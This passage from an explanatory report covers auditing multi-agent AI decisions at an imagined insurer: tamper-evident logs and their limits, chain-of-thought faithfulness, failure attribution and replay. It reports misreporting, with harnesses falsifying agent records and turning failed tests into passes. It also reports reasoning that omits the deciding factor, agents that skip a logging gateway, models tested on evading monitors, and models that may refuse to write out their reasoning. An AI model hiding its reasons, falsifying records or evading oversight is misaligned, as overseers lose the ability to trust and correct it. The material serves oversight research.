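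| Keep two versions | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |

Both cases that the chain misses involve the final entry, the same weakness that *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* found. The last row covers an operator who keeps two internally valid logs and shows one to the customer and the other to the regulator. Each log passes every check on its own, so only a published root can expose the discrepancy.

Compared with a plain log, full protection raised the median recording time from 20 to about 48 microseconds per event and storage from 272 to 512 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. The researchers estimate the fees for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and at $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network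 and assumed the prices. At nine entries per claim, $2.30 would cover about 11,000 of the insurer's claims.

Smaller batches cost more to anchor but leave fewer recent events without an anchor. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events unanchored, while a batch of 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes but costs a tenth as much.

A blockchain is probably more than the insurer needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If the parties can agree in advance on a trusted outsider, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is useful when two organizations in a dispute have no such agreement. The study did not test these alternatives, and its workloads were synthetic apart from 38 real events used to check the timing.

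### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent acts without going through the recorder, no entry is created, so the chain has no broken link.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn this into a proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The audited party writes and signs its own log. It may leave events out, but the proof assumes it never invents any. An auditor who checks a claim such as "a person approved every payment to an escalated customer" can find it supported, contradicted or undecidable.

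Suppose the insurer's system paid two escalated claims, each with an approval. In a second possible history, it also paid another claim without approval and logged nothing about it. The log is identical in both histories. Its chain and signatures verify, and its latest hash matches the copy held outside. An auditor with only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" is wrong in the second history and "contradicted" is wrong in the first.

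The proof depends on the premise that an unrecorded violation would not appear in any independent record the auditor reads. A complete bank statement would make that premise false, because it would show the third payment. Anchoring the log with an outsider does not help, because the outsider receives a hash of whatever the insurer chose to log.

An auditor needs much less evidence to refute such a claim than to support it. One authenticated payment without an approval is enough to refute it, provided the approval records are complete and outside the insurer's control. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any violation.

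Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and shows three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The auditor still cannot say that the agent broke a rule, because people also use the agent's account and one of them may have sent the fourth email. A second record must therefore identify who acted as well as what happened.

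### The 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of failure occurred. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent, call its tools and write its record. They added a hash chain to the record written by the coding assistant aider, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

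The chain verified in all 28 runs. It worked as designed, because the harness hashed the false record and nobody changed it afterwards.

The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness that recorded every model request and reply, every process started, and every file changed. A program then compared the two logs. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record was a fabrication or an alteration. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

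This was an easy test, since the researchers had planted the errors and knew what to look for. A later test is more convincing because they fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It also reported problems in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all of them real gaps that nobody had planted. For example, the harness SWE-agent rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

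Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three human readers detected 37% of the altered copies, with a 10% false-alarm rate.

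The outside log can also miss falsifications. A model that knew the rules tried 35 times to hide a fabrication by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record, and every attempt succeeded until the researchers tightened the rule. They also built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the log of model traffic recorded the false passes. Only the log of processes revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

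All these tests used single coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. The method should also work for a deliberation, because every turn an agent takes is a call to a model. An outside log of those calls would include agent C's objection and show that agent B never received the invoice. It would not record the pooling of the probabilities, which happens in the insurer's own code, but an auditor could recompute the result from the logged replies. If the software gave all three agents a doctored invoice, the outside log would record the doctored version.

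### Who should keep the log?

The insurer has three candidates:

| Who keeps the log | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The whole process, including the vote or pool | Whatever it fails to write or falsifies |
| Separate gateway | Every call that passes through it | Calls that take another route |
| Third party, such as a bank or model provider | Its own dealings with the insurer | Everything else |

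Most developers currently rely on the agent software to keep accurate logs. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model from another company also found no independently checkable records.

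A gateway is a separate program that checks and logs each tool call. Kodathala's gateway runs on a computer to which the agent has no access rights, so a manipulated agent cannot edit the log, but it can still bypass the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their own built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. To prevent this, the operator has to disable the built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's, restrict the agent to a network whose only exit is the gateway, or keep the passwords on the gateway so that calls made any other way fail. Like Aegis, such a gateway does not record discussion that involves no tool calls.

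A gateway run by the insurer protects the record from the agents but not from the insurer. Dai and colleagues addressed this problem by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which matched their outside log byte for byte. For payments, the bank already keeps an independent record. Neither the provider's records nor the bank's could replace the insurer's own log, because the bank has no record of the deliberation and the provider does not see the handler's approval.

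Zhao and colleagues recommend that standards require a named second writer for every type of consequential action and regular comparison of the two records. For the insurer, that would mean checking payments against bank statements and agents' replies against the provider's copies. Comparing in both directions matters because it can reveal both payments missing from the log and logged payments that never happened.

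### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A log that nobody can change conflicts with a customer's right to have personal data erased. Deleting agent C's objection would break the chain at entry 2, even if the insurer had a legal duty to delete it.

To allow erasure, the system encrypts the text of each entry, stores it outside the chain, and puts only a hash of the text into the chain, along with details such as the time and type of event. The insurer can then erase the text by destroying the encryption key, which makes the stored text unreadable. The hash stays in place, so an auditor can still verify the chain.

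Kodathala's system clears the encrypted text once its retention period ends. It keeps the row, marks it as redacted and records the redaction in the chain, so an auditor can tell an official erasure from tampering.

How a system generates its keys determines what it can erase. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then derives a separate key for each event from the batch key. This lets an auditor open three events out of a thousand without seeing the rest. But destroying a single event's key does not erase the event, because the recorder can derive the key again from the batch key. The insurer would have to destroy the batch key, which also affects the other events in the batch unless it re-encrypts them first. An independent random key for each claim would make erasure requests from individual customers simpler to handle.

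A bare hash can also leak information. If an entry contains only a decision and an amount, an outsider can hash every plausible combination until one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the insurer destroys that number together with the key.

After an erasure, the auditor can still prove that agent C filed an objection before the handler approved the payment, but not what the objection was, whether it was sound, or whether the handler answered it. The auditor also cannot check compliance with any rule that depends on the erased text. If a former employee produces a copy of the objection, the auditor cannot verify it against the hash once the random number is gone. The insurer can no longer use that case to set its threshold unless it keeps the confidence figures and the outcome in a form that no longer identifies the customer.

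Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on whether the remaining details still identify a person. The insurer can destroy its own key, but the model provider's logs may hold a readable copy of the same conversation, and the insurer has to get that erased as well.

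## Does the recorded reasoning show why the agents decided?

An auditor who has checked the insurer's log against an independent second record can trust that agent C wrote that the invoice predates the accident. But hashes and signatures can't show whether the date is why C opposed payment. Any reasoning text in the log is only partial evidence of C's reasons. The auditor can investigate a suspicious factor mentioned in the text, but other factors may have influenced the decision without being mentioned.

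In a second invented claim, for €1,800, all three agents had the same documents. Their pooled confidence in refusal was 0.80, and the insurer refused the claim without a handler seeing it. Every agent cited the date on the invoice, but the deciding factor was the customer's postcode, which belongs to a district with many past fraud cases.

### Four texts that can pass for a reason

Most current models write a working text before they answer, known as reasoning text or a chain of thought. A log may contain this text, or it may contain one of three things that are easy to mistake for it:

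| Text | Where it comes from | Agent C on the second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | The model, before it answers | "Invoice 3 March, accident 9 March. Bad district for fraud. Probably refuse." |
| Summary | The provider's software, working from the full reasoning | "Compared the dates and found a discrepancy." |
| Message | The model, writing for the other agents | "The invoice predates the accident, so we should refuse." |
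| Later explanation | The model, when somebody asks | "I refused because the claim lacked a valid invoice." |

The postcode appears only in the full reasoning. The other three texts are all true, but an auditor who read only those would never think to ask about the postcode.

The later explanation is the weakest of the four because the model may write it without access to its earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide, models released before GPT-5.6 do not by default receive their reasoning from earlier turns. If an auditor asks such a model on Friday why it refused a claim on Monday, it has little more than the visible conversation to work from. Its answer is a plausible reading of the transcript that another model could have written just as well.

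### What the providers release

The insurer's choice of model largely determines which of these texts it can log. The table draws on OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers models that anyone can download and run.

| Provider | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|
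| Anthropic | Never; returns an encrypted copy | On request for recent models |
| OpenAI, hosted models | Never; returns items the customer cannot read | On request |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No; returns an encrypted signature | On request |
| DeepSeek | Yes, in a field beside the answer | |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes, unless the request excludes it | |

An operator can lose its reasoning summaries without noticing. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier Anthropic models return a summary by default whenever reasoning is switched on, while Claude Opus 5.5 returns an empty field unless the request asks for the summary. If the insurer's requests set a fixed reasoning budget, as some older models require, Opus 5.5 rejects them with an error that the insurer would notice. But if the requests already use the newer adaptive setting, which Opus 4.6 also accepts, switching models causes no such error, and the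 log has blank entries in place of the summaries. McCanna, who writes a personal blog, found a similar gap when he looked for the reasoning in the session files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The files contained a 600-character signature and no text.

The encrypted copy doesn't help an auditor much, because only the provider can read it. The insurer can store it and send it back so that the model can continue a conversation. The insurer also can't reliably get around this restriction by telling an agent to write out its thoughts in its answer, because several recent Anthropic models may refuse such requests.

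The providers have their own reasons for withholding the text. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI deletes stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, which means training a rival model on its outputs. Auditors' needs probably won't outweigh these concerns soon.

A summary can also omit reasons that appear in the full reasoning. Anthropic has a different model write the summary and says that it preserves the key ideas, but whoever designs the summary has to decide what counts as key, and a passing remark about a postcode may not. If the full reasoning mentioned a decisive factor in 60% of cases and the summary kept 70% of those mentions, the auditor would see the factor in only 42% of cases.

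### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers cannot read a model's real reasons directly, so they create one. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and note its answer, then ask again with a hint added that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

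faithfulness rate = switches with the hint mentioned / all switches to the hinted answer.

Cases in which the model keeps its answer don't count, because nothing shows that the hint had any effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are poor estimates for anything an insurer would install today. But they show that models trained to reason at length can leave out what influenced their answers.

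Even a model that always mentioned the hint when it changed the answer would score below 100% on the raw formula, because some switches happen by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, a rate of 25%. If it also switches to that answer on 20 questions when the researchers ask twice without a hint, then about 180 switches are due to the hint, and the rate is closer to 50/180, or 28%.

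Deciding what counts as a mention is harder. A model can name a hint at the end, when comparing it with its result, without having used it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore has a language model judge each text instead of searching for keywords. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests models trained to reason, goes further by asking three judge models whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently counts as unfaithful.

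That rule is stricter than an auditor needs. If agent C had written "bad district for fraud, but let me look at the invoice", the judges would have to mark the text as unfaithful, even though the insurer would have learned what it wanted to know. The judges also see only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they miss any admission that comes later. Two papers with different judging rules can therefore report very different rates for the same behavior, and an operator should check the rules before comparing the rates.

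*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the whole method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the postcode made agent C examine the invoice more closely, and C then decided the claim based on a wrong date it found there. C's reasoning about the date would accurately describe the last step but leave out why C looked so closely. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help the customer, since claims from other districts may have had the same wrong date and nobody checked.

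A hint could produce reasoning so bad that the same model would reject it without the hint, or it could add a slight bias at every step. It could also act only early, when the model frames the question, or only late, when it weighs the evidence. To separate these cases, *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers that follow. For agent C, an auditor could cut the text after each sentence, let the model finish it 100 times from each cut, and record the share of refusals. A jump from 30% to 75% after the sentence on the district would locate the influence there. A slow climb over twenty sentences would suggest a bias that can't be seen in any single sentence.

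This requires the raw text and a way to restart the model partway through it. An insurer can do that with a model it runs itself, but not with a hosted model that provides only a summary.

### Monitorability is a moving target

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect behavior they would want to know about. It can be high even when the reasoning is incomplete, as long as the important parts appear. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper in which they called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

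Their caution looks justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship model, reported that monitorability had decreased compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the result doesn't mean that an agent reading insurance claims will hide things. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and an outside auditor with only a summary is in a much worse position than OpenAI.

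The trend may continue for reasons unrelated to any model's honesty. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work in numbers before writing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until no human could read the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

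For the auditor, the practical question is how much to conclude from silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a postcode decided a claim, and that the reasoning mentions such a factor 25% of the time when it matters and never otherwise. If she finds no mention, the probability falls to

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08.

She has learned almost nothing from reading the whole text. If the mention rate were 90%, the absence of a mention would lower the probability to about 1%, which would make the reading worthwhile. An operator that wants to treat clean reasoning as reassurance therefore has to measure the mention rate on its own agents, and again after every model change.

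### When the reasons pass between agents

The hint tests above questioned one model at a time. In a deliberation, each agent also writes for readers whose answers it may change. An agent that leans towards refusal by 0.55 to 0.45 can write a message that gives only the case for refusing, particularly if its instructions tell it to defend a position. The message then omits the doubts that nearly changed the agent's answer. Agents' public messages can also differ from their private answers, which is another reason to read a message as advocacy.

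Copied arguments cause a different problem. Suppose C cites the invoice date in round one, and A and B repeat it in round two while moving towards refusal. The log then shows three agents giving the same reason, which looks like corroboration. But A may have checked the invoice or followed C because C's message sounded confident, and A's own message would read the same in both cases.

The hint test can be adapted to tell these apart by treating C's contribution as the hint. The insurer reruns A's second round many times and varies what A can see. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

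| What A sees from C | Share of runs in which A refuses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The argument about the invoice | 25% |
| C's probability of 0.90 for refusal | 70% |
| Both | 75% |

Here A's message cites the invoice, but C's number almost entirely determined A's conclusion. A reviewer should count the invoice argument once, as C's, and disregard the apparent agreement. The insurer can run this test only if its log contains the exact prompt that A received.

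Agents can communicate without words by sending each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. Mashayekhi cites one system that explores this, CIPHER. A log could store every such exchange exactly, protect it with a hash chain and anchor it daily, but a human reader still couldn't tell what the agents told each other. Rerunning the agents with altered inputs would still work, because it depends only on their inputs and outputs.

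### Should the log include private reasoning?

Mashayekhi's draft requires that a decision be auditable from public claims, evidence and objections, without access to private reasoning. "Public" means visible to the authorized participants, so the insurer would not have to publish anything. The draft lets an agent use any private computation to produce an entry.

A record of only the agents' public claims works with any model, including hosted ones whose providers withhold the reasoning text, and it lets agents from competing companies deliberate together. More importantly, an outsider can check a public claim against the world, such as whether the invoice predates the accident, without knowing what went on inside agent C. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, similarly leaves out reasoning.

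The rule is weak because it accepts any private process that ends in a respectable public claim. Three agents inside one company's system could settle a case by exchanging embeddings and then publish a tidy set of claims and objections. The record would satisfy the draft's rules, even though it would be an explanation written after the decision.

One argument for logging reasoning as well is that providers monitor it themselves. OpenAI monitors complete runs of Astra inside the company, including chains of thought, and has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. According to Gizmodo, it has also said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehavior. OpenAI probably wouldn't do this if it considered the text worthless. Under some international guidance on AI agents, developers should also log reasoning traces. If nobody saves the text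 at the time, a rerun may not reproduce it.

Logging the agents' reasoning can make the log more sensitive, because the text may repeat a customer's medical or financial details and speculate about them. It can also make readers too confident that they know why the agents decided, because fluent reasoning looks like an explanation even when it leaves out the deciding factor.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The draft stops one participant from demanding another's reasoning, but that rule doesn't prevent the insurer from saving its own agents' reasoning. The disagreement is about what an audit is for. Public grounds are enough for judging whether the refusal was justified, but not for finding out whether the insurer refused the customer for a reason it may not use, since it could have done so even if all the grounds are valid.

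On the second invented claim, the difference looks like this:

| What went wrong | Public record | Public record and full reasoning | Rerun with another postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents misread the date | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The garage misprinted the date | Caught if someone asks the garage | Same | Missed |
| The postcode decided, and the reasoning mentions it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
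| The postcode decided, and the reasoning is silent | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The public record is more useful for explaining the agents' decisions when many claims are compared than when one is read alone. Suppose the insurer pulls every claim with an invoice dated too early and finds that the agents refused 80 of 100 from the suspect district and 30 of 100 from elsewhere. Although no single entry is false, the difference in refusal rates shows that something besides the date matters. It doesn't prove that the postcode is responsible, since claims from the two areas may also differ in size or type.

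The insurer should first require public grounds for every decision, then save the reasoning or its summary where the provider releases it, and use that text to suggest which factors to test. When a refusal is contested, the insurer should rerun the case with only the suspected factor changed. If the agents refuse in 60% of 50 runs with the original postcode and in 30% of 50 runs with a neutral one, the 30-point gap is about three times its standard error of 9.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With three agents and two rounds, those 100 runs take 600 model calls, which is practical for a complaint but not for every claim. The test works only while the provider still offers the model version that made the decision.

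## Can an auditor find the agent and the step that caused an error?

After a wrong decision, the insurer wants to know which agent to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step without which the outcome would have been right. Current methods identify the right agent in about 70% of ordinary failures and the right step in about half. The experts who label the correct agent and step also often disagree with each other.

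In a third invented claim, the insurer paid €2,500 for an accident on 9 May, although the policy had ended on 30 April:

| Step | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A | Misread the policy as running until 30 June; voted to pay |
| 2 | Agent B | Never received the policy; repeated A's date and voted to pay |
| 3 | Agent C | Had the policy and instructions to check dates; raised no objection and voted to pay |
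| 4 | System | Counted three votes and paid |

Suppose also that any objection from C would have sent the claim to a handler.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the usual definition. Take a failed run τ, replace agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action, leave everything before it alone, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake is a decisive error when

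Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the corrected run. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Correcting step 1 would probably have prevented the payment, because B would have had no false date to repeat. Correcting step 3 would also have prevented it. Correcting only B's vote would not, since A and C would still have outvoted B two to one. Under the rule, A is therefore at fault. This is debatable, because the definition also includes adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, that means C would do its job once B's vote was corrected, which would make B's mistake decisive too.

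*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule under which C is at fault. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover, so the decisive step is the one where that agent misses it. The two rules suggest different repairs, one to how A reads documents and the other to how C checks them. Neither rule identifies the software that failed to send B the policy.

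### How far do human experts agree?

Work on these failures started with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which sorted them into 14 types. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the collection at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and lists three groups of failures: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts derived the types from traces, and a language model then applied them at scale. Some types would fit the insurer's agents well, such as withholding information from other agents and ignoring what another agent said, both mentioned in *LumiMAS* (2025). But each label describes a whole run, so the insurer could learn from it that checking had failed and still not be able to trace the error to step 3.

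Zhang and colleagues labeled the agent and the step that caused each of the 184 failures in Who&When, a dataset drawn from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. Much of the work took place outside the log, such as visiting a website to check whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the page had never contained it.

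Chen and colleagues labeled 220 failures from three systems and measured how well the experts agreed before any discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.72 on which agent caused the error and 0.64 on which step did.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) found much less agreement. Three experts reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they considered a cause of failure. They differed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that looking for a single cause is often a mistake, and it ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them.

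The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues had a rule for assigning blame between an agent and its checker, while In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guiding perspective. An insurer could avoid some disputes by choosing its rule before anyone reads the log. That would make the answers more consistent, but the rule could still be wrong.

### How well do models find the agent and the step?

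Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5%. Reading step by step identified the step most accurately, at 14.2%, barely above the 11.6% average for random guessing.

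*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of one set of failures and the right step in 6.9%. These figures measure quite different abilities. A model can pick the right agent because that agent seems generally careless, without detecting the specific mistake.

Results have since improved considerably:

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
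|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best methods of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' dataset | Reading the full log, 2026 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text | DeFA, 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The rows use different models and settings, so small differences mean little. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agent and step accuracy for its method than for seven others on both datasets. The best of the three 2025 methods, when run on the same newer model, found the step in 31.5% of cases. Roughly half of the improvement since 2025 therefore seems to come from better models and half from the method.

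DeFA has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then marks suspicious steps and follows their effects forward. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, a second agent left out one film when it compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The links led back from the count to the retrieved ranking, which contained the missing film, so DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. On the insurance claim, a similar link would show that B took its date from A.

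The 80.3% needs more caution. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This gives 12,326 failures with a known cause, but an inserted error can leave traces of its own. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that processed each step separately. It found the faulty step from the reasoning text alone in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the dataset's systems.

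In one of those systems, the reasoning text stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. Models not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses such models, so its lead probably doesn't come from spotting where the reasoning stops. But the insurer's agents will make their own mistakes rather than have errors inserted, so the 52.7% on Who&When is a better guide to how often DeFA would find them.

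A more complete log also helps. The method in the table's third row identified the right step in about 30% of cases with the full log, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Its accuracy in identifying the agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which stores only what agents wrote, cannot be attributed reliably. These figures support logging what each agent could see.

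For a single claim, this is good enough to suggest where an auditor should start reading, and it works somewhat better across many claims. Zhang and colleagues' three methods did poorly on single failures, but all three picked the same agent as the experts did as the cause of the most failures in a five-agent system. The insurer might learn from 200 wrong payments that C is its weakest agent, even if it can't tell which agent was at fault on 9 May.

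### Long logs and conflicting readings

Errors are much harder to trace in long logs. When Zhang and colleagues grouped failures by log length, step accuracy fell close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. DeFA handles long logs by splitting them into segments and showing the model one segment in full with summaries of the rest. The model that writes the summaries may leave out a detail that seems unimportant but matters for finding the error.

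Having several models read the log doesn't guarantee an answer either. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three models the same final responses and correct answers and found that they could disagree about what had gone wrong. It also notes that failed runs often finish without an error message. The insurer's wrong payment, for example, would look like any other until somebody compared the dates.

### Replaying a run with one message changed

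Replay lets the auditor test a suspicion instead of relying on a reader's judgment. She restores everything the agents had before step 1, replaces A's message with one that gives the correct date, and reruns B and C. If the system now refuses the claim, A's mistake may have been decisive. She can then restore A's original message and make C object instead.

Chen and colleagues had a program use the log to suggest steps that likely caused the error, then test them by rerunning the system. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the correct step in about seven more of the 220 failures. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gains are modest, perhaps because rerunning the system can only confirm or reject steps the program suggested.

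Randomness makes a single replay nearly worthless. Suppose one unchanged rerun in five ends in refusal by chance. If the auditor tests ten harmless steps with one rerun each, the probability that at least one looks decisive is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. As in the postcode test, she needs repeated runs of each version, including the unchanged one. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

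| Change | Runs that still end in payment, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A gives the correct date | 5 |
| C objects | 0 |

The first change lowers the payment rate by 70 percentage points and the second by 80. Either change would usually have been enough to prevent the payment, so the choice between A and C depends on the rule the insurer adopted. The two reductions can't be treated as shares of blame because they add up to 150.

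Like the postcode test, this one stops working once the provider replaces the model. The auditor could use stored replies instead, but then she can't test any changes, because B's stored reply will give 30 June as the end of the policy whatever date A states.

### What NovaFabric records

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system built around this distinction between running agents again and reconstructing what they did. The system saves each run as a "capsule" that includes the model calls, tool calls, file and network activity, and approvals. It saves this much because the model, the prompts, the tools, the retrieved documents and the computer's own software can each change separately. It then signs and timestamps the capsule and enters it in a Merkle log, which protects it in the ways already described for other logs.

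NovaFabric has four replay modes: exact, mocked, semantic and forensic. In mocked mode, it answers every model request from the capsule, so the model's randomness and later updates have no effect. Mocked replays made no live model calls in any of ten test scenarios. But only two of ten workloads with tools finished, because the system did not yet substitute stored tool responses. For the insurer, a mocked replay might therefore reproduce B's words exactly and then stop when an agent tried to open the policy database.

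The records also had gaps. NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every call to tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. But it doesn't yet capture some other types of event, so its records contained, on average, only 65% of what the scenarios were supposed to record. A comparison of capsules found all 140 planted changes. Such a comparison would help an auditor see whether May's prompts differed from June's, but not whether the difference mattered.

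Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls the software experimental, and no independent party has yet tried to verify the evidence it exports. The software is useful mainly for preserving what a live replay would need, except the model itself.

### What can be recovered without a log?

Sometimes only the final text survives, for instance when someone has copied it into an email and the log is gone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose Implicit Execution Tracing, which hides a signature in the agents' choice of words. Each agent has a secret key that slightly favors certain tokens, the words or word fragments a model writes, depending on the tokens before them. An auditor with all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent. For agent a, the score at position t is the average fit over the next w tokens:

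f(t, a) = (1/w) × (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)),

where x is the fit of a single token. Where the highest-scoring agent changes, the auditor assumes that a new author begins.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right author. Language models guessing from the text alone scored below 33%. The hidden signal did not significantly reduce accuracy on two sets of math problems.

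Identifying which agent wrote a message is much easier than identifying which agent caused a failure. When the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and recovered them using the hidden signal, they attributed the failure to the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% without the signal. Both results are below the 29.1% that Zhang and colleagues report for random guessing on what appears to be the same part of the dataset, so an auditor with a list of the agents might do as well by picking one at random.

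*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, uses these same results as its evidence on missing logs, so it doesn't provide a second test. It says that recovery cannot check whether a system followed its rules or repair a record that someone has altered. Recovery also has to be set up in advance, with agents that cooperate and an operator who controls how the model picks its words. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, so if one agent rewrites the whole discussion as a letter to the customer, the signature will mostly be that agent's own.

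Even under good conditions, the method can identify only who wrote the words that remain. It might show that A wrote the sentence about cover until 30 June, but not that C had the policy and said nothing.

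## What can measure the confidence of a group of agents?

Failure attribution begins after the insurer has paid. To stop a wrong payment, the insurer needs a number, available when the agents decide, that is usually lower when they are wrong. Agreement among the agents is the most obvious candidate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because language models tend to make the same mistakes and to copy one another.

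### Seven signals for one claim

The table applies seven signals to the €3,200 claim, for which agents A, B and C gave final probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 for paying. In the formulas, y* is the leading answer, y₂ is the runner-up, cᵢ is the confidence agent i states in its own answer, and P is the equal-weight opinion pool.

| Signal | Formula | Value for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, averaged | (c₁ + … + c_N) / N | 0.60 |
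| Vote share | Votes for y* / N | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Top probability of the pool | P(y*) | 0.60 |
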